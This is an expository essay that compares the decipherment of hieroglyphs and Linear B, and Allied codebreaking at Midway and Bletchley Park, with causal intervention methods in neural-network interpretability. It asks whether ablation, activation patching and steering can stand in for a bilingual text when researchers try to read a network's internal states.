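# Causal intervention as a substitute for bilingual texts in reading neural networks

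## What a bilingual text gives a decipherer

Decipherers try to recover the meaning of writing that nobody can read any longer. They usually look for help from outside the script, and they most want a bilingual, a text that survives both in the unknown writing and in a language they know. The Rosetta Stone is the famous example.

Researchers who study neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, face a problem similar to decipherment. They try to work out what the numbers inside a network stand for while it runs, and they have no parallel version of those numbers in English. But unlike an archaeologist with a clay tablet, they can intervene by changing something inside the network, running it again and seeing what comes out differently. The question is whether enough of these interventions can replace the missing bilingual text, or whether people must still supply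 the concepts before they can learn from an experiment what anything means.

A bilingual text helps a decipherer in three separable ways: it shows which groups of signs form units, it shows what those units stand for, and it lets the decipherer check a proposed reading.

### The Rosetta Stone

In July 1799 French soldiers were rebuilding a fort near the Egyptian town of Rosetta when an officer noticed writing on a stone from a demolished wall. The stone had three bands of text: hieroglyphs at the top (mostly broken away), demotic (a cursive Egyptian script) in the middle, and Greek at the bottom. The French could read the Greek, which was a decree of King Ptolemy V. It ended with an order to put up copies in sacred, native and Greek characters, so they knew that the other two bands held the same decree.

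Decipherers had to find where each demotic word began and ended before they could ask what a sign meant. The Greek text helped because wherever it had a king's name, a cluster of signs should appear at roughly the same place in the demotic, and recur when the name recurred. Leibniz had recommended using personal names this way in 1714. Antoine-Isaac Silvestre de Sacy, a French linguist, used the method to pick out the names of Ptolemy, Alexander and Arsinoe. In the hieroglyphs, the scribes had already marked off certain groups of signs with oval rings, which Egyptologists call cartouches. A French scholar had guessed as early as 1762 that the rings held the names of kings or gods.

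Once a decipherer matches a group of signs to a Greek word, the Greek word gives their meaning. Proper names also link signs to sounds, because a translator replaces the Greek word for "birth" with an Egyptian word that sounds nothing like it, but keeps "Ptolemaios" roughly as it sounds. The royal names were what codebreakers call cribs, stretches of unread text whose content is known or guessed in advance. (In wartime, codebreakers sometimes obtained cribs by provoking the enemy into sending predictable messages.) Thomas Young, an English polymath, matched the signs in Ptolemy's cartouche to the sounds of the name, tried the same with the cartouche of a queen called Berenice, and derived thirteen sound values, of which six were right, three partly right and four wrong.

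Young's score shows why checking is a separate task. A single name allows several ways of assigning sounds to signs, and the name alone isn't enough to determine which is correct. Jean-François Champollion assigned them differently and then tested his values on another name. An obelisk from Philae had a Greek inscription and an Egyptian one, which were not translations of each other but both mentioned Ptolemy and Cleopatra. Champollion's signs for *p*, *l* and *o* appeared in the expected places in Cleopatra's cartouche. His sign for *t* did not, and he decided that two different signs could spell the same sound. Adjustments of that kind can make almost any reading fit, so it was important that the same values also gave the names of many more Greek and Roman rulers.

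Even with the Rosetta Stone, deciphering hieroglyphs took twenty-three years. The three texts were not exact translations, and Young made little progress by trying to match them phrase by phrase. Champollion also needed Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, which Egyptian Christians had continued to use in church. He read the name Ramesses partly because a round sign looked like the sun, and the Coptic word for "sun" is *re*.

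### Linear B, which had no bilingual

Linear B is the script on several thousand clay tablets from Bronze Age palaces. Arthur Evans dug up the first of them at Knossos in Crete in 1900, and an American and Greek expedition found some 600 more at Pylos on the mainland in 1939. Chadwick (1958), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, told the story from the inside: John Chadwick was the philologist who joined the decipherer, a young architect named Michael Ventris, in the summer of 1952. When script and language are both unknown, he wrote, scholars had usually thought decipherment possible only with a bilingual to start from. (The two can come apart. Etruscan uses a form of the Greek alphabet, so scholars can pronounce it, and for the most part they still cannot understand it.)

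Fifty years of attempts on Linear B had shown how easy it is to propose a reading when nothing can contradict it. In 1930 the Swedish archaeologist Axel Persson read the name of Poseidon on the rim of a jar, but Ventris later examined the jar and concluded that the marks were not writing. Vladimir Georgiev, a Bulgarian, took the language to be archaic Greek mixed with something older, so he could count words that looked Greek as support and assign the rest to the older layer. Ernst Sittig matched Linear B signs to those of ancient Cyprus by frequency and shape and considered fourteen of the matches certain, but only three were right.

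The people who made progress started by identifying the script's units. Emmett Bennett, who edited the Pylos tablets, worked out by comparison alone which marks were different signs and which were the same sign in different handwriting. According to Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024), popular accounts probably overlook his achievement more than anyone else's; the University of Cambridge credits much of Ventris's success to Bennett and Alice Kober. The script has about 89 signs, far too few for one sign per word and far too many for an alphabet, so each sign had to stand for a syllable.

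Decipherers also worked out what some words meant before anyone could pronounce a syllable. Many tablets are lists with small pictures, such as a man, a woman, a horse or a tripod, next to numerals. A word that regularly accompanies one picture is probably the name of the thing pictured. A word in front of a sum means "total". In 1927 A. E. Cowley picked out two words that follow the picture for women and must mean "boys" and "girls", though he guessed wrongly which was which. Chadwick thought it possible in principle to understand texts in an unknown language without knowing the sound of a single sign. Decipherers could use the pictures this way because a modern reader already knows what a horse looks like. Any such link from an unread sign to something already known can be called an anchor.

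Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, wanted to know what the signs could show about grammar without assuming which language they recorded. She found that the word for "total" had two forms, one used for men and one class of animals, the other for women and another class of animals, which she took as evidence of gender. She also found words with three forms, one short and two longer, which she took as evidence of inflection, changes in a word's ending that mark its grammatical role.

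Inflection matters because it shows which signs in a syllabic script share sounds. Written in syllables, the Latin *dominus*, *domini* and *domino* would end in the signs *nu(s)*, *ni* and *no*, which share a consonant. So when only the last sign of a Linear B word changes, the alternating signs probably share a consonant too. Gender endings show which signs share a vowel, because different words with the same ending, such as *dominus* and *servus* or *domina* and *serva*, have the same vowel in their last signs.

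Ventris collected such links on a large scale. In August 1951 he listed 159 Pylos words that seemed to inflect. He added spelling variants, such as a name in which the scribe had first written one sign and then corrected it to another, presumably of similar sound. By the end of September he had a grid with fifteen rows for consonants and five columns for vowels. Here is a corner of the version he had reached by February 1952, with the signs given by their modern numbers:

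| | Vowel I | Vowel II | Vowel V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant VII | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant VIII | 30 | 52 | 06 |

Anyone holding this table knew that signs 41, 12 and 31 began with the same consonant and that 12 and 52 ended in the same vowel. It did not tell them which consonant or which vowel. The grid carried the finding of units one level deeper, to the parts of a syllable, and it did no naming. (Ventris did pencil in some tentative sounds, mostly from comparisons with Etruscan, and Chadwick judged the arrangement of the signs much better than the sounds.)

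In June 1952 Ventris guessed that Kober's triplets were the names of towns and the adjectives formed from them, like "Athens" and "Athenian". If so, the Knossos tablets should mention Cretan places that kept their names into classical times. He started by assuming three sound values. Sign 08 was probably *a*, because it so often began words. He took signs 06 and 37 to be *na* and *ti* because they looked like the signs for those syllables in the syllabary of classical Cyprus, which scholars could already read.

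If 06 is *na*, every sign in its row of the grid begins with *n*, and if 37 is *ti*, every sign in its column ends in *i*. Sign 30, where that row and column cross, must then be *ni*. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour town near Knossos, which a syllabic script would have to spell something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Ventris therefore looked for a word of the form 08-?-30-? and found only one suitable match, 08-73-30-12. Sign 73 was already in the same column as 30, as it should be if the two signs are *mi* and *ni*.

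Now 12 was *so*, which made 41 *si*, 31 *sa* and 52 *no* without any further guess. Another common word, 70-52-12, became *?o-no-so*, which is Knossos if the missing consonant is *k*. A third looked like Tulissos, also in Crete. These three place names served the same purpose as the names Ptolemy and Cleopatra had for Champollion, but there was no Greek text to show where they occurred. Each name also helped identify many signs it didn't contain, because signs in the same row or column of the grid shared a consonant or a vowel.

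Ventris next turned to words whose meanings were already known. The words for "boy" and "girl" came out as *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, close to the old Greek forms *korwos* and *korwa*. "Total" came out as *to-so*, Greek for "so much". This was a respectable check because the pictures and sums had established those meanings without using the sounds. Ventris had expected a language related to Etruscan and distrusted the result. He called the note a "frivolous digression" and warned his correspondents that the idea would probably lead nowhere. Within weeks he had changed his mind and announced on BBC radio that the tablets were in Greek.

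Ventris had worked out his sound values from the same tablets he was now reading, and he wrote to Chadwick that a court of law might suspect him of having rigged the material beforehand. Chadwick had by then independently reached some of the same new values. He concluded that either the values were right or Ventris had planted them for others to find, but scholars who had never met Ventris needed stronger evidence.

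A tablet excavated at Pylos in June 1952 provided independent support for Ventris's decipherment of Linear B. It wasn't clean enough to read until 1953, when Carl Blegen, who led the dig, tried the sound values Ventris had assigned to Linear B signs. The text is an inventory of vessels. Next to pictures of tripod cauldrons the signs read *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods", and next to a single one *ti-ri-po*. Among the smaller vessels, *qe-to-ro-we*, "four-handled", appeared beside a picture with four handles, *ti-ri-o-we-e*, "three-handled", beside pictures with three, and *a-no-we*, "without handles", beside one with none. Blegen wrote to Ventris that this seemed "too good to be true" and asked whether coincidence was excluded.

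The tablet more or less settled the dispute over Ventris's decipherment. He had assigned sound values to the signs before anyone could read the tablet, so he could not have fitted them to it, and the scribe had drawn the listed objects beside their names, so others could check his readings against the pictures. A few scholars still rejected the decipherment. The most persistent, A. J. Beattie of Edinburgh, conceded that this text had probably done more than anything else to persuade his colleagues.

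Ventris identified the units of Linear B remarkably well from internal evidence, but to work out what they stood for he drew on outside evidence from pictures, Cypriot signs, Homer's geography and eventually the whole of the Greek language. He managed without a bilingual because he had several small external clues and a grid that let him infer much more from each one.

### What there is to read in a network

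A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the list, each layer working from the previous one's output, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the multipliers used in the arithmetic, which number in the billions in a large model, until the predictions are good. Engineers don't decide what any particular number in an activation should stand for.

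An activation may hold thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of raising some of the numbers and lowering others. A feature is a single unit of the network, or a direction, that researchers treat as one variable in the hope that it tracks one thing, such as whether the text is in French. Its label is the word or description they attach to it.

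Choosing the features is the network version of Bennett's problem, and researchers often use a sparse autoencoder for it. This is a second network trained on many activations from the first. It learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few directions from a long list, often tens of thousands or more, and training discourages it from using many at once. The result is a set of candidate features, like a sign list with no readings attached.

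### The argument

The case for doing without a bilingual can be set out in a few lines.

1. Decipherers need outside texts because they can only observe a fixed corpus.
2. A researcher can alter a network and rerun it at will.
3. What alteration reveals includes what a bilingual reveals.
4. So researchers who study networks can dispense with the bilingual.

Premise 1 should refer to "outside sources of meaning" rather than "outside texts", because Ventris deciphered Linear B with outside anchors but no outside text. His corpus was not quite fixed either, since excavators were still finding tablets, and nobody could read the decisive one until after he had finished. But he could not obtain a tablet to suit his question, or remove a sign and see how a scribe would have continued the text. With the new wording, the premise is close enough to the truth. Premise 2 is true of software, at least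 for anyone who has a copy of the network. Researchers routinely delete internal states, swap them between runs and push them in chosen directions.

The dispute is over premise 3. Suppose a researcher deletes a feature and the model stops producing French. The experiment establishes, more firmly than observation alone could, that the feature affects French output. It is less clear whether the experiment also names the feature, because the researcher used a concept they already had to recognise the missing output as French.

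A defender of the premise can answer that a language model gives a decipherer a much better starting point than a clay tablet does, because its inputs and outputs are in languages people already read, so every experiment starts and ends with readable text. A sceptic will point to Ventris's grid. By the spring of 1952 Ventris knew a great deal about how his signs related to one another, and most of it was right, but he still needed the name of a town in Homer to identify one of the rows as *s*.

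## Ablation, patching and steering

In every intervention a researcher overwrites one internal state while the network runs, lets the later layers compute from the new value, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the size of the change as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

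Here *x* is the input, *z* is the chosen internal state, and *m* is the measure of the output. In the ordinary run, *z* takes the value *z₁*. The researcher replaces this with *z₂*, and the "do" marks that value as set by hand.

Setting a state's value matters because the state can carry information that nothing later in the network uses. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word they spell from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Overwriting a state and watching the output shows whether the later layers depend on it.

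A language model computes its next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure a patch's effect by the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A component that raises both logits equally does not change this difference.

### Ablation

Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as a neuron, a direction in activation space, or an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones). Later layers still take input from the component, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for its activation. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another input picked at random.

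The choice of replacement value affects the result. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 when a model reads a true statement and 1 when it reads a false one. Zero is lower than even the value for false statements, so zero ablation pushes every verdict towards "false" instead of removing the neuron's influence. The average, 2, favours neither verdict, but the neuron may never have that value. A randomly sampled value is always one that occurs, but about half the time it comes from a statement of the same kind and changes nothing, so the researcher has to average over many samples.

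Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put this on a scale where the neuron's ordinary value is +1, its value on the matching statement with the opposite verdict is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Zero ablation gives the neuron in the example a dose of −2 when the statement is true and +2 when it is false. It therefore doubles the signal in both cases, but also reverses it when the statement is true. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for each pair of statements, and the dose from resampling depends on the random draw.

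A related worry is that the network could not have produced the replacement value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages both push a network too far from activations it could actually have. This is one reason many researchers take their replacement values from real runs.

If the output gets worse after an ablation, the component mattered for those inputs, at least with the replacement used. The result doesn't show what the component mattered for. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to detect that the sentence is in English, that it is about the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Deleting a component that handles any one of these could make the answer wrong.

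If deleting a component leaves the output unchanged, that does not prove the component was unused. Another component may substitute for it. If a later component works whenever either A or B does, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both breaks it. The information may also be spread over many neurons, so no single deletion has a clear effect.

### Patching

Patching replaces an activation with one from a run that the researcher picks for the contrast it offers. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

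1. The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and saves its activations. This is the clean run, and it scores 3.0.
2. The researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in". This is the corrupted run, and it scores −1.0, so the model prefers Paris.
3. The researcher runs it on the Louvre sentence again, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the Colosseum run. This patched run scores 2.0.

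The share of the effect that the patch restores is the distance it moved the score, divided by the whole distance between the two ordinary runs:

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

Patching this one activation is enough, for this pair of sentences, to move the score three quarters of the way from Paris to Rome. An activation late in the network already contains the results of everything before it, so several components in a chain can each restore 75%, and the figure doesn't measure one component's share of the computation.

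The percentage can also mislead when a patch damages the model. If the damage left the model with no preference between the two cities, the score would be 0, which the formula counts as 25% restored. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately to see whether Rome's logit rose or only Paris's fell.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the clean activations were necessary for the behaviour, whereas copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the answers can differ with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output does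 not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the same head's output in the clean run does stop the circuit from producing "Prize", so a researcher who tried only the restoration experiment would have wrongly called the head unimportant.

A positive patching result is more specific than a positive ablation result because the two prompts have most things in common. If one sentence is about Angela Merkel and the other is about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that respond to political leaders in general, since those do the same thing in both runs. The researcher's choice of prompts therefore determines what patching can find.

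### Steering

Steering adds something to an activation instead of replacing it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the usual form:

h̃ = h + αv

The original activation is *h*, the added vector is *v*, and α sets how strongly to push. A common way to compute *v*, described in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), is to take the average activation over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that don't. Subtracting the average for English texts from the average for French texts gives a vector that may push the model towards French.

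If adding a steering vector shifts the model's output, the researcher has learned that this vector is sufficient at this strength, though other vectors may work equally well. If nothing happens, the vector, the layer or the strength may be wrong, and the researcher can't tell which from this experiment.

A steering vector that makes a network write French may not put it into the state it has when it is about to write French without steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether steering has this effect, starting with a case where the right answer was known. The researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit inside the activation and left the written text unchanged.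 If the model was computing from the edited state, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to that edited state. This happened 80% and 91% of the time in two versions of the task, against about 2% for comparable edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the move, the next state changed to match.

They then tested ordinary steering on two tasks: translating English into Spanish with a Llama model and putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model. Each prompt contained examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples didn't show what the task was. Adding a steering vector built from correct prompts largely restored the behaviour. But the vector was 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between activations on shuffled and correct prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. It had very little effect when shrunk to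 the natural length. Inserting the real activation from the correct prompt at the same layer produced less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers, whereas the oversized vector produced 82% of that effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen.

The steering therefore worked without recreating the state the model naturally has. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was strong, so their result doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that the interpretation of the hidden bit in the first task had evidence behind it that the steering vectors lacked, because the researchers knew what the next move should do to the state and could check that it did.

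### The Hittite spy

In *The Hittite problem*, Aryaman Arora uses a thought experiment to show what interventions provide when nobody can read the internal states. A Hittite spy has infiltrated the government of the neighbouring Hurrians. The spy can tamper with all incoming information, such as weather reports and tax records, and with the memos that officials send one another. The spy can also see what the government decides. But the memos are encrypted, the Hittite cryptographers have made no progress, and bribery is useless because no single official understands how the encryption works.

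The spy can still experiment. Zero ablation corresponds to erasing a memo, which Arora thinks might just cause confusion and make some superiors angry with their subordinates. In a network, likewise, zero may not be the value that represents "no information". Mean ablation corresponds to replacing a memo with the dullest one ever sent through that channel. If the government then ignores a flood, the spy has probably found the office that reports disasters. Resampling corresponds to substituting random old memos. If the population then goes hungry, someone on that channel was responsible for agriculture. Patching corresponds to feeding false information to some officials and not others, which lets the spy trace which chain of command carries it.

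With enough patience, the spy could draw up a useful, well-tested chart of the whole administration and still be unable to read the memos. Suppose the spy copies a memo during a flood and slips it in on a dry day, and the government responds by sending out grain. The memo might say that the river has burst its banks, but it might equally say "send grain" or "do what we did last spring". Further experiments could distinguish between some of these. If the memo also made the government move cattle uphill, "send grain" would look less likely. But the spy has to think of the possible meanings before testing them.

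The spy can also read the system's inputs and outputs, even though the memos are encrypted. The spy already knows words like "agriculture" and "disaster", understands weather reports and can recognise a famine. Every name on the chart comes from these readable inputs and outputs, which language models have too. The spy's limits are therefore worst for memos deep inside the bureaucracy, with many offices between them and any decision.

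### Dallas, Austin and Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to read a language model's intermediate steps. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

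To look for a middle step, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to imitate the output of the model's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers labeled each relevant feature by looking at the texts on which it was active, then sorted the features into groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital". Tracing how the groups influenced one another in the substitute suggested the two-step route.

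Then they intervened on the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual value and observing the others. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model name things that weren't capitals. Some agreement between groups of features follows automatically from how the researchers apply the intervention, so they rely most on the model's final output.

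When "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" in the prompt, the model answers "Sacramento", and the same procedure finds a group of "California" features. In the decisive experiment, the researchers used the original Dallas prompt but suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that, because Dallas was still in the prompt. Something between the city and the answer determines which state's capital the model gives, and other parts of the computation can use a replacement for it. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The swap therefore shows that the two-step route exists and can control the answer, but not that the model depends on it alone.

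The swap is also good evidence for the label "Texas", since the experiment could have contradicted it. But researchers who already knew what Texas is had chosen the label beforehand by reading texts, and the intervention only checked it. The check also couldn't separate "Texas" from some other descriptions of the same place. The experiment would have come out the same way if they had called the group "the place governed from Austin".

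Another difficulty is that the features belong to the substitute rather than the original model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report how closely the substitute imitates the original. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller research model, a complete substitute predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. When they disturbed a substitute and its original in the same way, the two responded fairly similarly one layer later but diverged in later layers.

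Despite this, Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take the Dallas experiment as the best available standard. The features are the substitute's, but the original model answered "Sacramento". If the substitute misrepresented the original, it would tend to predict effects that did not appear. That seems right, and the tripod tablet was convincing for the same reason, since the evidence could have contradicted the reading. However, the experiment supports the "Texas" reading only for this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

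An output can easily seem to confirm an explanation, as an arithmetic example shows. Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature they had labelled as a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is consistent with adding 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

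### States the network never enters

An intervention is meant to show how a network normally works, but a large enough intervention may make it work abnormally. In some experiments on Haiku, the researchers multiplied feature values by as much as 15. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined what happens when an intervention produces a state that no ordinary input would.

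Interventions can produce unnatural states even without large multipliers, because values that all come from real runs can still form a new combination. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal position of the state at the far right with the vertical position of the state at the very top gives a point √2 × *r* from the centre, well outside the disc. They also measured three popular methods on real networks, and all three produced states further from the natural ones than ordinary variation would explain.

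This often does no harm. If the later layers don't respond to the direction in which a state has moved away from its natural range, the output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which it does matter. The network takes four numbers as input and has three units, each of which outputs a positive value if a weighted sum of the inputs is large enough and zero otherwise. It classifies the input as A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Natural A inputs activate the first or the second unit, natural B inputs activate none, and no natural input activates the third.

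Now apply the usual steering recipe. The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit takes the first two numbers and subtracts the last two:

0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

The network now answers A, as the researcher hoped, but entirely through a unit that has never been active on a natural input, which the output alone does not reveal. Moving the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states makes the effect disappear.

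The damage can also stay hidden. In an extended version of the same network, the altered state gives the expected answer in one context but switches to a third category in another, where the unaltered network would not. Researchers would have to test every context to rule out hidden damage.

Two methods partly address the problem of interventions pushing activations away from their natural states. When learning where in the activations a variable sits, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls altered states towards natural ones with the same content. In a language model this reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate, but they stress that it lowers the risk without removing it. The other method is to steer along the shape formed by the natural states. For questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural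 Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the model's own activations. Steering along the curve produced outputs much closer to those the model gives without intervention. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same for predictions that depend on the average of a set of numbers.

If an intervention pushes a state outside its natural range, the effect is evidence about how the disturbed network behaves. A meaning assigned to the state on that basis may not match anything the network does without the intervention.

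### Compensation for a deleted component

The last problem is that deleting part of a network can have too little effect, because other parts compensate. In 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that a few attention heads copied the name to the output. When they deleted these heads, other heads did the copying instead. In 2023, a second group found similar behaviour in a much larger model and called it the Hydra effect. The replacement made up for roughly 70% of the lost effect.

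Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) quantify the GPT-2 case in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The model's logit for the right name is ordinarily 2.57 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Deleting the three main name-copying heads changes this difference by only 0.28. That small change understates the heads' importance, since deleting them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate deletions.

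Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore delete each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once with them removed, and look for candidates whose deletion has a larger effect when the main heads are gone. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did as much damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on removing the main heads in particular. The method also identified useful additions to known circuits in eight other models.

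"Backup" suggests a component that waits until it is needed. Ahmad and colleagues think this is usually the wrong picture. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then weakened those neurons' signal by degrees, along the scale described earlier, and measured what other components contributed at each step. Many of them had been pushing against the right verdict all along. As the main signal weakened, so did their opposition, in proportion, until they began to support the verdict. They fitted a straight line:

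contribution = own + γ × dose

Suppose *own* is 0.5 and the slope γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1.0 in the ordinary run, at a dose of +1, and +0.5 with the signal gone, at a dose of 0. Someone who compared only those two runs would think the component had started helping, when in fact it had stopped opposing the signal. Of the 81 directions that Ahmad and colleagues could test, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative in 52 of these, as in the example, and the other 16 reinforced the main signal. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at doses left out of the fitting.

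Their evidence comes from one task and a single position in the text, and they selected directions recognisably related to truth or falsity. However, they also checked the GPT-2 heads, and seven of the ten they could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of change in one small model. As the researchers deleted ten attention heads one at a time, the heads that suppress copying lost almost all their strength, and the combined response of the backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the deleted heads to the backups did not produce that growth. Some compensation may therefore come from reduced suppression, while some depends on longer routes through the network.

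A small effect after one deletion is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. The obvious response is to delete components in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and including single neurons or using a larger model would add many more. Gong and colleagues avoid that search only because someone had already worked out which three heads to remove first.

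## Codebreakers, field linguists and playback experiments

People experimented on systems they couldn't read long before neural networks. Wartime codebreakers tricked the enemy into sending messages that would help break the code, and biologists played monkeys' calls back to other monkeys. Philosophers have argued for decades about what a linguist could learn by questioning speakers of an unknown language without limit.

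### Messages the enemy can be made to send

In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks a message, gets it encrypted with the secret key, and compares the two versions. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. An eavesdropper has to work out the table from clues such as letter frequencies. An attacker who can have "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" encrypted gets the whole table at once, because that sentence contains every letter. The sentence and its encrypted version form a short bilingual text, which the attacker created by choosing the sentence.

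The US Navy did something similar in 1942. Weadon's *The Battle of Midway* describes the main Japanese naval code as a list of about 45,000 five-digit numbers, each standing for a word or phrase, which clerks disguised by adding numbers from a table. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers could read only 10 to 15% of the code. By the following spring they could read enough to see that Japan was planning an operation against a place called "AF".

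Joseph Rochefort, who ran the codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor, thought, with some evidence, that AF was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific. According to Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, codebreakers on Corregidor in the Philippines had first made the link on 13 March, and place codes beginning with A seemed to belong to American territory. But in mid-May some naval staff in Washington still thought AF was Samoa, the US West Coast or Hawaii.

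Donald Showers, a young officer who sat at the next desk, later described how the codebreakers settled whether AF meant Midway. His colleague Jasper Holmes knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii, and knew that the undersea telegraph cable to the island still worked. Holmes suggested sending an order over the cable, which the Japanese couldn't overhear, telling Midway to radio an uncoded report that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese picked up the false report and passed it on in code. On 22 May the American codebreaking unit in Melbourne circulated a translation in which AF reported having "only enough water for two weeks".

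The Melbourne analysts noted that they had asked Honolulu to check the message, and that it would confirm AF as Midway if it was authentic. Until they knew who had sent the complaint, they had learned only that AF was short of water.

The reasoning went like this:

1. The codebreakers made one known place, Midway, report a particular fact.
2. They expected the Japanese to repeat that fact in code.
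3. They could already read the part of the Japanese message about water.
4. The sign for the place that was short of water therefore stood for Midway.

The intervention produced a crib, because the codebreakers knew what the provoked message would be about. It worked only because they could already read most of that message. They could have identified AF without first guessing Midway, by telling every American base in the Pacific to report a different fault and seeing which fault the Japanese attributed to AF, but they would still have needed a list of bases.

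### Laying mines to obtain a crib

British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used a similar trick against the German navy's Enigma, a machine that scrambled letters with a set of rotors. To find each day's settings, they used electromechanical machines called bombes, which searched for settings that could have turned a guessed piece of German text, called a crib, into the intercepted letters. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, says the bombes were useless without cribs.

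The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines to provoke German messages, a practice known as "gardening". After the Germans had swept a channel, they had to announce that it was open again. Some of their units had no Enigma machine, so they often sent the announcement both in Enigma and in a simpler dockyard cipher. When the two texts were identical, breaking the dockyard version gave Bletchley the exact German text of the Enigma message.

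That is almost a Rosetta Stone made to order, since the same text existed in a cipher the British could read and in one they couldn't. Cryptographers usually hesitate to call gardening a full chosen-plaintext attack, because the British could influence the subject of the message but not dictate its wording. They could, however, learn the wording by reading the version in the dockyard cipher.

Bletchley's dependence on cribs became clear when it lost them. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted a new Enigma machine and their own cipher. The weather codebook that had been supplying cribs had also changed, and Bletchley could no longer read the U-boats' messages. It could read them again that December, after British sailors had recovered the new codebook from a sinking submarine. On 10 March 1943 the Germans changed the weather codebook again but kept the same machine. Without its supply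 of known text, Bletchley could not read the messages until 19 March, when it managed to use reports of convoy sightings as cribs instead.

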